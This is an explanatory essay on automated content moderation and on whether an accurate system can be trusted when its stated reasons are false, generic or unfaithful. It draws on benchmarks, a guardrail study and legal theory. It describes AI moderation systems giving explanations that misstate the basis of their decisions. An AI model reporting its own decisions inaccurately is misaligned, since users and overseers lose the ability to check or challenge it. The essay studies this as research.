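# Can accurate automated moderation be trusted when its explanations are wrong?

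## What an automated moderation decision consists of, and how its explanation can fail

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts a platform will allow under its rules, and acting on those decisions. Platforms automated parts of it early, with spam filters and lists of banned words. Since about 2017, they have used machine learning for a growing share of the decisions that people used to make. The digital-rights group EFF now regards automation as a permanent part of how platforms govern speech.

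More recently, these systems have begun to explain their decisions. Some language models write a short argument for each one, and European law requires platforms to tell users why they have restricted a post. A system can therefore remove a post that deserves removal and give an explanation that is false, irrelevant or made up. People disagree about whether to trust such a system if its removals are mostly right, and their disagreement is hard to follow without first knowing what a moderation decision consists of.

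### The parts of a decision

In an invented example, a football supporter posts: "Bloke behind me called our keeper a [slur]. Disgusting, ban him for life. My brother's right about the refugees in the away end, though. Vermin, the lot of them." The platform's hate rule forbids comparing people to animals because of their ethnicity, religion or refugee status, but expressly lets users quote a slur in order to condemn it. The platform removes the post. The removal is correct because the supporter endorses the brother's description of refugees as vermin. The quoted slur doesn't break the rule, since the supporter condemns it.

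That decision has five parts, beginning with the facts: what the post contains, whom it concerns, and what its author thinks of the words in it. *VARM-Bench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 8,000 Chinese social-media comments, divides this stage unusually finely. For each comment, it records the target of the abuse, whether that target is a person or a group, whether the comment names the target or only implies it, and whether the commenter endorses the attack, opposes it, reports it or mentions it neutrally. In the football post, the stance changes halfway through. Because *VARM-Bench* allows only one target and one stance per comment, its scheme can represent the post correctly only if the system picks the remark about refugees as the one that matters.

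A person or system must then select the provision that fits the facts and check its exceptions. The policies can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words of policy at the social network Bluesky and over 26,000 at Meta. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labelling content, gives one reason for this length. Platforms mostly forbid their frontline reviewers to use discretion, and machine-learning models have none, so policy writers try to settle every nuance in advance. They do not always succeed. In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) describes moderation as finding facts, identifying rules and also choosing between conflicting values.

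The facts and the rule together should yield the label, such as "hateful" or "allowed". Enforcement, the action the platform takes based on the label, is a separate choice. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes platforms that sent a post to a human reviewer when a hate-speech system's confidence was moderate and removed it automatically only when confidence was very high. For graphic material, a platform might show a warning screen.

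The last part is the stated reason, the explanation that the user receives. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires one whenever a hosting service restricts content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and the facts and circumstances, which are roughly the other parts of the decision.

### Three kinds of system

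A careful human moderator would work through those parts roughly in order. Automated systems need not, and some of them skip the middle altogether.

The simplest design is a classifier that outputs only a score. Its developers collect thousands of posts that people have already labelled and adjust a statistical model until its scores separate the violations from the rest. They don't give the model the rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a classifier as inferring the policy indirectly from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. The classifier might give the football post a score of 0.96 for hate, and if the platform has set its threshold at 0.90, it removes the post. This process produces no finding of fact or choice of rule that anyone could read.

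A language model can instead take the policy and the post as text and write a label with an argument for it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works like this, so a developer can change the policy by editing a document, without retraining the model. When Majumdar and colleagues added Bluesky's enforcement rules to bare definitions of each label, the models they tested flagged roughly half as many posts. The output also looks far more like a decision. The model might write that the post's author condemns the slur but endorses the comparison of refugees to vermin, and so breaks the hate rule. But that argument may not describe how the model arrived at "remove".

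The remaining design attaches a template notice to a classifier. When a post's score crosses the threshold, a program looks up the category and sends the user a text that an employee wrote months earlier for every post in that category. The notice may well mention facts and a rule, but the classifier didn't use them to produce the label.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited several products that fall between these types. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy but returns only a probability, while Meta's LlamaGuard 3 returns a safe-or-unsafe flag with a hazard category. Platforms also combine systems. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content worth examining, then passes it to a slower model that reasons from the policy. At Bluesky, outside software assigns labels such as nudity, and human moderators assign labels for threats, intolerance and rudeness.

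### What accuracy measures

Researchers judge all these systems mainly by their labels, which they compare with reference labels that human annotators have usually set. Four measures recur:

- Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the reference labels.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations.
- Recall is the share of violations that the system flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low.

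Kayyali warns that a platform advertising a "99% accurate" classifier could have any of several such measures in mind. When violations are rare, the choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose users publish 100,000 posts, of which 400 break the rules, and a system deals with them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
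| Left up | 100 | 98,700 | 98,800 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

The system classifies 99,000 posts correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. Its recall is 300 out of 400, or 75%, but its precision is only 300 out of 1,200, or 25%, which means three in four removals are mistakes. The system wrongly removes fewer than one in a hundred innocent posts, but there are so many innocent posts that the wrong removals outnumber the correct ones. The F1 score of 0.375 partly reflects this problem, but accuracy does not, since a system that removed nothing would have a higher accuracy of 99.6%.

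Something similar happens on real platforms. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe, so a system that flagged nothing would have been about 97% accurate. When they gave four general-purpose models the full policy, precision ranged from 0.31 for GPT-5.6 to 0.55 for Gemini 3.5. At the lower end, about two in three flagged posts were acceptable. By contrast, Bluesky's own moderation service flagged no acceptable posts (precision 1.00) but missed nearly nine violations in ten (recall 0.12). Only about 27 of the posts were unsafe, so a few cases either way would noticeably shift the precision and recall figures.

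An average can also hide whom the errors affect. Chance and Chang tested systems on 300 posts containing slurs. Many of the slurs were "reclaimed", meaning that members of the insulted group use the word among themselves with pride or affection. WildGuard, a model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its accuracy was 0.37, and all of its correct decisions were on posts where the slur was derogatory.

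None of these measures depends on the reasons a system gives, so a system could score 100% on all four while attaching the same irrelevant explanation to every removal.

### Four defects of a stated reason

Count the football post among the 300 correct removals, then, and consider what the platform might tell its author.

The explanation "We removed your post because you called a player a [slur]" contains a *false fact*, or in the terms of the research it is not grounded. The man in the row behind called the player that, and the supporter only quoted him. Software has long confused quoting a word with using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that even recent language models of the time failed at the distinction and so flagged posts that repeated harmful language only to rebut it. In those cases the confusion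 produced a wrong label, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect. Removing the football post is still right because of its remark about refugees, so the mistake is a hidden error, a mistake in the basis of a decision whose label is correct.

Or suppose the notice quotes the vermin remark accurately but cites the platform's ban on threats of violence. The post contains no threat, so the platform has cited the *wrong rule*. Language models can also make this error. OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the models' written reasoning may contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy they are applying. But rules overlap. Majumdar and colleagues describe a crude post about Christ that one model labelled intolerant and another merely rude. Of the two researchers who reviewed the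 pair, one preferred the first answer and the other accepted both. A cited rule therefore counts as wrong only if the post does not break it, and not just because another reader would have chosen a different one.

A harder case is the notice "We removed your post because it compares refugees to vermin, which our hate rule forbids." The post does make that comparison, and the rule does forbid it. Suppose the post also contains a slur. An engineer deletes the sentences about refugees and runs the classifier again, and the score falls only from 0.96 to 0.95. The engineer then restores those sentences and deletes the slur instead, and the score falls to 0.40. The label depended on the slur, which the notice doesn't mention. The stated reason is *unfaithful*, meaning that it is plausible, and even correct as an argument, but doesn't describe what produced the decision.

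Template notices run this risk because whoever wrote the template never saw the post. Explanations from language models are hardly safer. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, call explanations obtained by prompting intrinsically unfaithful, because the model merely generates them alongside the label. Yuan and colleagues likewise decline to treat the reasoning in their benchmark as a record of the model's internal process. Chance and Chang offer some evidence that explanations and labels can change separately. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory usage to the prompt, the models' explanations drew heavily on the definitions' vocabulary, whichever label they supported, while the labels changed less. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model could be describing the same grounds in new words.

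Finally, the supporter might read, "Your post goes against our terms of service." This reason is true but *generic*, so it gives nobody anything to check. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, alleges in its *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2025) that the reasons Facebook filed in the EU's public database always cited section 3.2 of its terms, whatever the violation, and that section 3.2 covers every kind of prohibited conduct.

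Language models also write generic reasons, but longer ones. Yuan and colleagues audited 300 explanations that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote without special training for the task. Of these, 98.7% were grounded and all were coherent, but only 22.8% gave a justification specific to the comment. Naming a particular word does not always help either. Elbakian and Carton give a hypothetical example in which a system's stated reason for removing a comment is that it uses a particular word as a personal attack. Only a quotation of the comment shows that its author was using a form of the word to praise some barbecue.

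The four defects can occur together, and some are easier to spot than others. The supporter knows that the accusation about the slur is false, and anyone with the rulebook can see that a threat is missing. A generic reason is obvious, though it may hide any of the other defects. Detecting an unfaithful reason requires not just the notice but also access to the system or a great many comparable decisions.

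### What is in dispute

All of these notices accompany a correct removal, so whether they matter depends on which question one is asking.

"Is the label right?" concerns only whether the label matches the reference label, and for the football post it does. "Is the decision justified?" is harder to answer. There are certainly good grounds for removing the post, but the system may not have acted on them, or the platform may not have communicated them to the user. The first defect separates the decision from the grounds, and the second separates the explanation from them. "Is the system entitled to enforce?" is about authority, or legitimacy. Huang stresses that platforms restrict fundamental freedoms without constitutional authorisation or democratic approval, and argues that correct decisions alone cannot make up for this.

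Whether a moderation decision is correct, whether it is justified, and whether the person making it had the authority to do so are separate questions. If a coin toss decided whether to remove the football post, the label could be correct, but the decision would have no justification. A careful reviewer who relies on a bad translation may be justified in making a decision that is wrong. An intruder using a moderator's stolen password could remove the post and give a sound reason, but would have no authority to remove it.

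In the disputed case, then, a system's labels match the reference labels at a high rate, with few wrongful removals and few misses. But for an appreciable share of its correct labels, the explanation contains a false fact, cites the wrong rule, is unfaithful, or is too generic to check. The question is whether the people subject to this system have good grounds to rely on its enforcement.

One view is that automated moderation can be trusted even when its explanations are wrong, because accurate outcomes are enough and good explanations are at most a courtesy. Another, close to what Huang asks for in hard cases, is that enforcement deserves trust only where true and relevant reasons support the decision. A third is that a decision must follow from the written rules without added premises. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) turned this third view into a method for auditing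 moderation decisions at Reddit.

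## The view that accurate outcomes are enough

People who think accurate outcomes are enough can point to the football post. The platform falsely tells the supporter that it removed the post because of the slur. The supporter may well be annoyed, but the post did break the hate rule, and a correct notice would not have kept it up. By contrast, an accurate system would have helped someone whose harmless post was removed, or a refugee who keeps reading that refugees are vermin because a system missed the remark. On this view, nearly all the harm that moderation causes or fails to prevent comes from wrong labels.

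Trust in a system should therefore depend on its error rates, weighted by the harm each kind of error does and compared with those of the platform's alternatives. Reasons matter only to the extent that they lower those rates. Suppose a platform can choose between the system in the earlier table, which wrongly removed 900 posts and missed 100 violations, and a rival that writes a careful explanation for every decision but wrongly removes 1,100 posts and misses 120 violations. Choosing the rival would give users better explanations, but the platform would wrongly remove 200 more posts and miss 20 more violations.

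Explanations also take money and time that a platform could spend on its labels. According to *CoPE*, platforms earn very little on each post, and each decision by a large general-purpose model costs cents. At one cent per decision, a billion decisions a day would cost $10 million. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 each time they ran a commercial model over 4,000 Bluesky posts, or about 0.4 to 1.6 cents a post. Not all of that pays for written explanations, since the models also have to read the policy. *CoPE* also says that a model that takes longer than 100 milliseconds cannot filter posts in real time, so either users wait or abusive posts circulate in the meantime.

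Keller (2022) made a broader complaint in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, comparing the EU's faith in rules and procedures for moderation to a map in a Borges story that is as large as the territory it depicts.

### Relying on results that nobody can explain

Medicine offers a precedent for relying on outcomes without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that patients improved justified both treatments. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

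Defenders of accurate moderation argue that a system's measured error rates should count for more than its stated reasons. Similarly, a patient should want a doctor to follow a careful trial over a plausible theory when the two disagree.

The medical argument, however, justifies relying on a system only for the particular decision on which someone has tested it, using realistic data, and only if the checks continue afterwards. A neural network once predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals did, and it ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The ranking correctly forecast who would die under normal treatment, but using it to decide who could do without intensive care would have killed people. Similarly, testing a moderation system on English insults does not show that it works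 on memes.

Human moderators are the usual alternative to automated ones, and the reasons they give also deserve some suspicion. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems too. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly from overestimating how transparent human decision-makers can be. A moderator who removes the football post after a few seconds and then picks "hate speech" from a menu may sincerely believe they removed it because of the remark about refugees, when they actually removed it because of the slur. An engineer can delete a sentence from the post and run a classifier again to see whether the decision changes, but nobody can run that test on the moderator.

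Hill sets out this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. For moderation, the second premise looks weaker, because if people and machines both give unreliable reasons, we could ask both to do better. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard, arguing that some situations justify asking more of algorithms. Scale may be one relevant difference, since a moderator's blind spot affects one queue of posts, while a classifier's affects the whole platform. Defenders of the outcome view can answer that a blind spot that large would produce a pattern of wrong labels, which a good test should find.

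### Judging the system instead of the case

Legal scholarship offers a different argument for caring about error rates. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argued that platforms that enforce rules on so many posts will inevitably make mistakes, so the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Her example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020. Within weeks, Facebook's automated systems were blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospital staff, while scammers' mask advertisements still ran. Tightening the system would have blocked more scammers but also more volunteers, and taking more care over individual notices would not remove that trade-off.

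Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, criticises the view of moderation as a courtroom in which every user has a case and deserves ever more due process. She calls the result "accountability theatre". The decisions that matter most come earlier, in the design of the system. For instance, if a platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, it changes many outcomes at once, and a user who appeals against a single removal will never learn of the change. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, concluded that moderation should draw on administrative law instead of judicial process.

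This supports the outcome view only in part. Douek thinks that perfecting each decision is the wrong goal, but she also wrote in 2021 that balancing speech against other interests requires "much greater transparency of reasoning", along with more candour about error rates. A platform that published its error rates without explaining why it chose them would not satisfy her. She asks for reasons for the rules and trade-offs more than for decisions on individual posts.

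One also cannot neatly separate the system from its cases. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, in a reply to Douek quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), objected to calling some things systemic and others not, and described systems thinking as "both the ocean and the wave". One false notice to one football supporter is trivial, but if the same template sends false notices to a million people, that is also a fact about the system, and someone who takes Douek's approach has reason to care about it.

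### Whether writing reasons improves the labels

A system that has to argue for a label before giving it might label more accurately, as people sometimes do when they have to write down their thinking. If so, even someone who cared only about outcomes would want the reasons, which the argument so far has treated only as extra work.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this on guardrails, the models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Earlier studies had compared reasoning guardrails with label-only ones that also differed in size, design or training data. Na trained two versions of each of two base models on the same public collection of 127,465 examples, each with a verdict and a written chain of reasoning. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other only the verdict. Na also trained a different kind of network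 that can only output labels.

| Base model | Parameters | F1 with written reasoning | F1 with label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The scores are out of 100 and average three tasks: spotting harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. Na trained each version three times, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.4, so the gap of 0.07 between the Llama versions is too small to count as a difference. T5 scored seven points lower when it reasoned, but Na suspects the cause is a weakness in how that type of model generates text, and gives the result less weight.

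LeanGuard, the label-only network, reads the whole text in a single pass. It scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner, a published reasoning guardrail trained on the same collection, which scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. Na claims only that the small network is good enough, because its more recent pretraining may explain the lead. LeanGuard needs roughly a hundredth of the computation, because a reasoning guardrail writes about a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another, and each takes a pass through a larger network.

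LeanGuard also did better when Na limited wrongful removals by setting the thresholds so that each system flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while the 1-billion-parameter reasoning guardrail caught 10.1%.

Na then looked at when the reasoning model reaches its verdict. Na used a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts something from a network's internal activity. Na fitted the probe to the activity at the moment of the verdict and applied it to the activity earlier in the written reasoning. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. When Na had the model write new reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na infers that the verdict is effectively settled before the model writes its reasoning, and that the reasoning then justifies it.

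This helps defenders of the outcome view, because if the reasoning does not produce the label, a mistake in the reasoning is no evidence of a mistake in the label. But the measurements don't establish that the reasoning plays no part. Verdicts would also be stable if the reasoning worked: an accountant who adds up the same column five times should get the same total each time, but still has to do the adding. The probe may also be detecting that a text concerns something dangerous, which the network could register early and use later to reach a verdict. A more direct test would alter the reasoning halfway through and check whether the verdict changes accordingly. The comparison between the two Llama versions doesn't depend on any of this, and in that comparison leaving out the reasoning did not make the results worse.

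It is doubtful how far the result applies to platforms. The largest reasoning model in the comparison had 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and Na did not test models that reason at length or use tools. The benchmarks mostly involve judging whether a text is harmful, without a long policy to apply. Na expects written reasoning to help where a decision takes several steps or combines several rules. The football post is such a case because the exception for condemned slurs covers only half of it.

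Guardrails have also done badly when researchers applied them to social media. Majumdar and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard on random Bluesky posts and measured an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories of harm and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from scored 0.44.

Results on other tasks fit Na's expectation fairly well. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained a language model with and without written rationales on 18 tasks, few of them related to moderation. Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 but raised it by more than 40% on all four sets of mathematics problems. By most of the measures they tried, rationales helped more on harder tasks. On 12 tasks, training with rationales also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, which would be useful to a platform that removes posts automatically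 only when confidence is high.

Hateful memes are among the harder cases to moderate, because a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be hateful together. Asking models to explain before answering has tended to lower their scores here too. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an F1 of 71.9 for a small vision-language model they had trained to answer directly. When it had to explain first, it scored 62.3. A larger model's score fell only from 75.0 to 74.5.

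Mei and colleagues then avoided this problem. They first trained the model on a policy manual, had it practise identifying targets and types of attack before it judged whether a meme was hateful, and rewarded explanations that led to confident, correct decisions. The larger model now explained first and scored 81.1, just above the 80.2 of the best direct system, so explanations need not reduce accuracy. However, the added reward depends on the decision that follows an explanation, not on whether the explanation is true, so an invented reason that reliably led to the right label would receive the full reward. Human raters judged that all of the new model's explanations supported its decisions, but gave them an average of only 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness.

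### Following a policy without giving reasons

A system that gives no reasons might be judging posts by a general sense of what sounds nasty rather than by the platform's rules. *CoPE* addresses this doubt with a 9-billion-parameter model that takes any written policy and a post, and outputs only a 0 or a 1. The paper lists explanations as future work.

The developers tried to make the model use the policy by training it on versions of each policy that ranged from very permissive to very strict, so that the same post would violate one and be acceptable under another. A model that ignored the policy and relied on offensive words would get many of these examples wrong. The developers then tested the model on posts and policy versions kept out of the training data. On hate speech it reached an F1 of 0.91, against 0.87 for OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and the two tied at 0.84 on a benchmark from outside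 the company. It scored lower on harassment, at 0.73.

Evaluators can test whether a moderation system follows a rule by changing the rule, keeping the post the same, and checking whether the label changes as it should. This supports the outcome view because the test requires only the system's labels, not its stated reasons.

However, the test excludes criteria that require inferring an author's intentions or checking whether a claim is true, and its developers wanted policies so clear that independent readers would nearly always agree. A rule that lets users quote a slur "in order to condemn it" comes close to requiring an inference about intentions. An AI labelling tool based on GPT-4 produced the reference labels under two wordings of the same policy, and people mainly reviewed the posts on which the two sets of labels differed. If the tool misread a post in the same way under both wordings,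 the mistake could easily have become the reference label.

### Accurate on which posts, and by whose labels?

A more general objection is that an error rate depends on the posts and reference labels used to measure it, and a platform can choose ones that make its system look more accurate. ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, shows how much the choice of posts matters. Besides the 1,000 random Bluesky posts, it contains 1,000 that Bluesky had already moderated, 1,000 that closely resembled those but had not been moderated, and 1,000 from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The table gives F1 scores for three of these sets and, for comparison, the score a system would get by flagging every post.

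| Posts | Judged unsafe by the researchers | Flagging everything | Bluesky's own system | Gemini 3.5 with the full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Already moderated | 83.7% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Similar, but never moderated | 34.6% | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

Gemini scored 0.92 on the posts Bluesky had flagged, but a system that flagged everything would score 0.91 there, as Bluesky did. Bluesky's zero in the bottom row is just as artificial, because the researchers chose posts that Bluesky had not flagged. Random posts are closest to what a platform handles every day, and on those Gemini's score is nearly three times Bluesky's, though Gemini still missed a third of the violations. Neither Bluesky's system nor any of the leading models with the full policy flagged any of the posts from verified organisations, and the researchers agreed that none of those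 posts were unsafe.

Defenders of the outcome view have a good answer to the question of which posts to test. They can require a platform to test the system on a random sample of the posts it will actually handle, report precision and recall separately, and break down the errors by type of content and affected group. None of this requires the system to give reasons. The pneumonia case supports the same approach, and a platform that reports 0.92 but omits 0.60 fails by the outcome view's own standards.

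This view is harder to defend when we ask whose labels accuracy is measured against. In ModerationBench, two of the researchers labelled each post independently and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But none of the labels came from professional moderators, and Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators follow. The researchers judged about 16% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be safe. Bluesky may have been too strict with those posts, or the researchers may have read its rules differently, and an F1 score cannot show which.

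Accuracy in moderation is measured against reference labels, and each label is itself a moderation decision that an annotator made for some reason. If the annotators overlooked the exception for quoted slurs, a system that overlooked it too would score as accurate. A drug trial that counts deaths avoids this problem, because a death does not depend on anyone's reading of a policy. A defender of the outcome view can reply that judging explanations is no easier, since somebody must read the post, interpret the rule and make a judgement that others may dispute. More annotators, and expert ones, would help in both cases. That reply is fair, but the outcome view still depends on sound reasons, at least those of the people who set the labels.

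ModerationBench also contains some evidence that labels and reasons tend to go together. Majumdar and colleagues divided the policy into 177 rules and had models justify their decisions on the already moderated posts with excerpts from it. When two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gave the same label, they tended to cite the same rules most often, with a rank correlation of 0.82. When their labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48. If matching labels usually come with matching reasons, a high rate of correct labels may be a reasonable sign of correct reasons, and checking every reason separately would waste effort.

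The correlations are only modest support because they compare total citations across many posts, so they don't establish that both models cited the same rule for the same post. Two models that both label a set of images as pornography will naturally both cite the rules on pornography. The models may also share a mistake, so researchers have to count directly how often a correct label rests on a wrong reason.

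Gemma 4 also never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules in its justifications, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. Neither model cited 40.1% of them. These gaps may be harmless, because half of the rules belong to the general rationale for the policy and 1,000 posts will not raise every exception. But the same gaps would appear if a model habitually skipped the exceptions.

Gemma 4 often labelled posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. In those cases, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these posts to decide which model had done better. They agreed on which label was preferable in only 40% of cases, and on which model had better support in the policy in 60%.

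## The view that a decision needs true and relevant reasons

When careful reviewers disagree about the right label for a post, a platform that removes it can hardly defend the decision by citing its accuracy, but it can tell the author why it removed the post. On the reasons view, the platform owes every author that explanation, even the football supporter whose post plainly broke the rules.

The argument runs as follows:

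1. Enforcement is an exercise of power. The platform takes down the supporter's words, or closes the account, whether or not the supporter agrees.
2. Anyone who exercises power over a person owes that person a justification.
3. A false or irrelevant reason does not justify anything.
4. A true reason that the platform could have given, but did not, does not make up for the false one.

If all four steps hold, the platform has not justified the removal to the supporter, even though a perfectly good justification exists.

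### What people do with reasons

The third step depends on what reasons are for. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer pointed out, in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons* and a section of the same name in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Giving a reason therefore involves a commitment about other cases. If the platform tells the supporter that it removed the post for containing a slur, it implies that it will also remove a newspaper's report of the same incident. But its own rule protects that report, so it has made a commitment it should not keep.

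In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the case for reasons on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests inside an institution that has power over them. For this, people must be able to influence the rules, adjust their behaviour to them and challenge mistakes. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs partly because of a statistical model's scores. Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

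Vredenburgh argues that false explanations are useless or harmful for these purposes. The supporter who reads that the slur was the problem may stop reporting racist abuse and carry on calling refugees vermin. In an appeal, the supporter would waste effort showing that the slur was a quotation, which is true but not a reason to restore the post. The supporter might even campaign for the policy to exempt quoted slurs, which it already does.

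A bare fact about the decision is often not enough either. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination against people with a mental illness and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have known what to do with the same information. A moderation notice that gives only a category or a score leaves the user in much the same position.

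However, Vredenburgh asks for the relevant rule, the considerations that support it or its application, and general information about how people can meet it. She does not usually require an account of what actually moved the decision-maker. For example, the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers who had earned little in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Once the general method was public, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed history of their own case.

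Her argument therefore counts strongly against notices that contain a false fact or the wrong rule, and against many generic ones. It counts less clearly against an unfaithful notice that quotes the vermin remark and cites the hate rule when the classifier actually reacted to the slur. The supporter could still learn from that notice what to change and what to dispute.

### Whether a private platform owes what a state owes

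The second step is the weakest, because the duty to give reasons developed as a duty of governments, and people can't opt out of dealing with a government body such as the tax office. The football supporter accepted the platform's terms, can post elsewhere, and is using a service that somebody else owns. A newspaper editor who rejects a reader's letter doesn't owe the reader an explanation, and it isn't obvious why a platform should owe its users one.

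One answer is that platforms now do some of the state's work. Fischman-Afori (2024), in *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, argues that the task of balancing free speech against other democratic interests has passed to private companies. Some of this work is required by law. Germany's 2017 hate-speech law required platforms to remove certain posts, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes duties concerning terrorist material and child sexual abuse. A company that removes a post to comply with a statute is exercising something close to public power. But Fischman-Afori also says voluntary moderation usually concerns content that is "awful but lawful". For those removals, the comparison with the state has to rest on the platforms' influence over public debate.

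Vredenburgh avoids the comparison by asking whether people can realistically stay out of an institution, whoever owns it. She applies the right to an explanation to private institutions that people cannot avoid, or that distribute goods so important that people can hardly refuse to take part. The right does not apply when the stakes are low. By this test, a trader who finds nearly all her customers through one social network has a strong claim to an explanation if it closes her account. The supporter who loses one post and belongs to three other football forums has a weak claim, if any.

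The supporter's acceptance of the terms matters less than it seems. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, reject the idea that informed consent is a one-time transaction. A user who accepts a rule against hateful posts has not agreed to whatever a classifier later does in the rule's name. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue that the American tradition of due process should "inform" safeguards for automated scoring, including tests by regulators and meaningful opportunities to challenge a score. A private body does not have to copy a court's procedures in full to provide such safeguards.

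A platform also has a more modest duty not to accuse people falsely, whether or not it resembles a state. A pub landlord can bar a customer without saying why. But if he falsely tells the customer that it was for stealing, he wrongs him, even if the customer had been starting fights and deserved to be barred. A platform similarly wrongs the supporter if it falsely accuses them of racially abusing a goalkeeper.

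The trouble with the modest duty is that a platform can satisfy it by saying nothing. It forbids false reasons without requiring true ones, so it would permit a generic notice. To get from honesty to an explanation, the reasons view still needs the argument about power, and that argument works much better for large platforms and serious sanctions than for every deleted comment on every forum. (European law imposes its own duty to state reasons, whatever the answer in moral philosophy.)

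### The *Chenery* rule

American courts have had to decide whether an official decision made for a bad reason can stand if there is a good reason for it. The leading case concerned Federal Water Service Corporation, which controlled a string of utilities. Under a 1935 Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, had to approve the company's reorganisation plan. While the Commission was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares. Under the fourth plan, these shares would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock.

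The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but still insisted that the managers surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, instead of converting them as other shareholders could. The reason it gave was that principles already set by the courts barred people in such positions of trust from trading in the company's shares during a reorganisation.

The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) found that the courts had laid down no such principle. The Commission then offered the better argument that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that its own long experience showed why a strict rule was necessary. The majority accepted that the Commission could act against such abuses on grounds of that kind, but it had not based this order on them, and a court had to judge "what the Commission did, not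 … what it might have done". The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and the purposes of the Act. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947.

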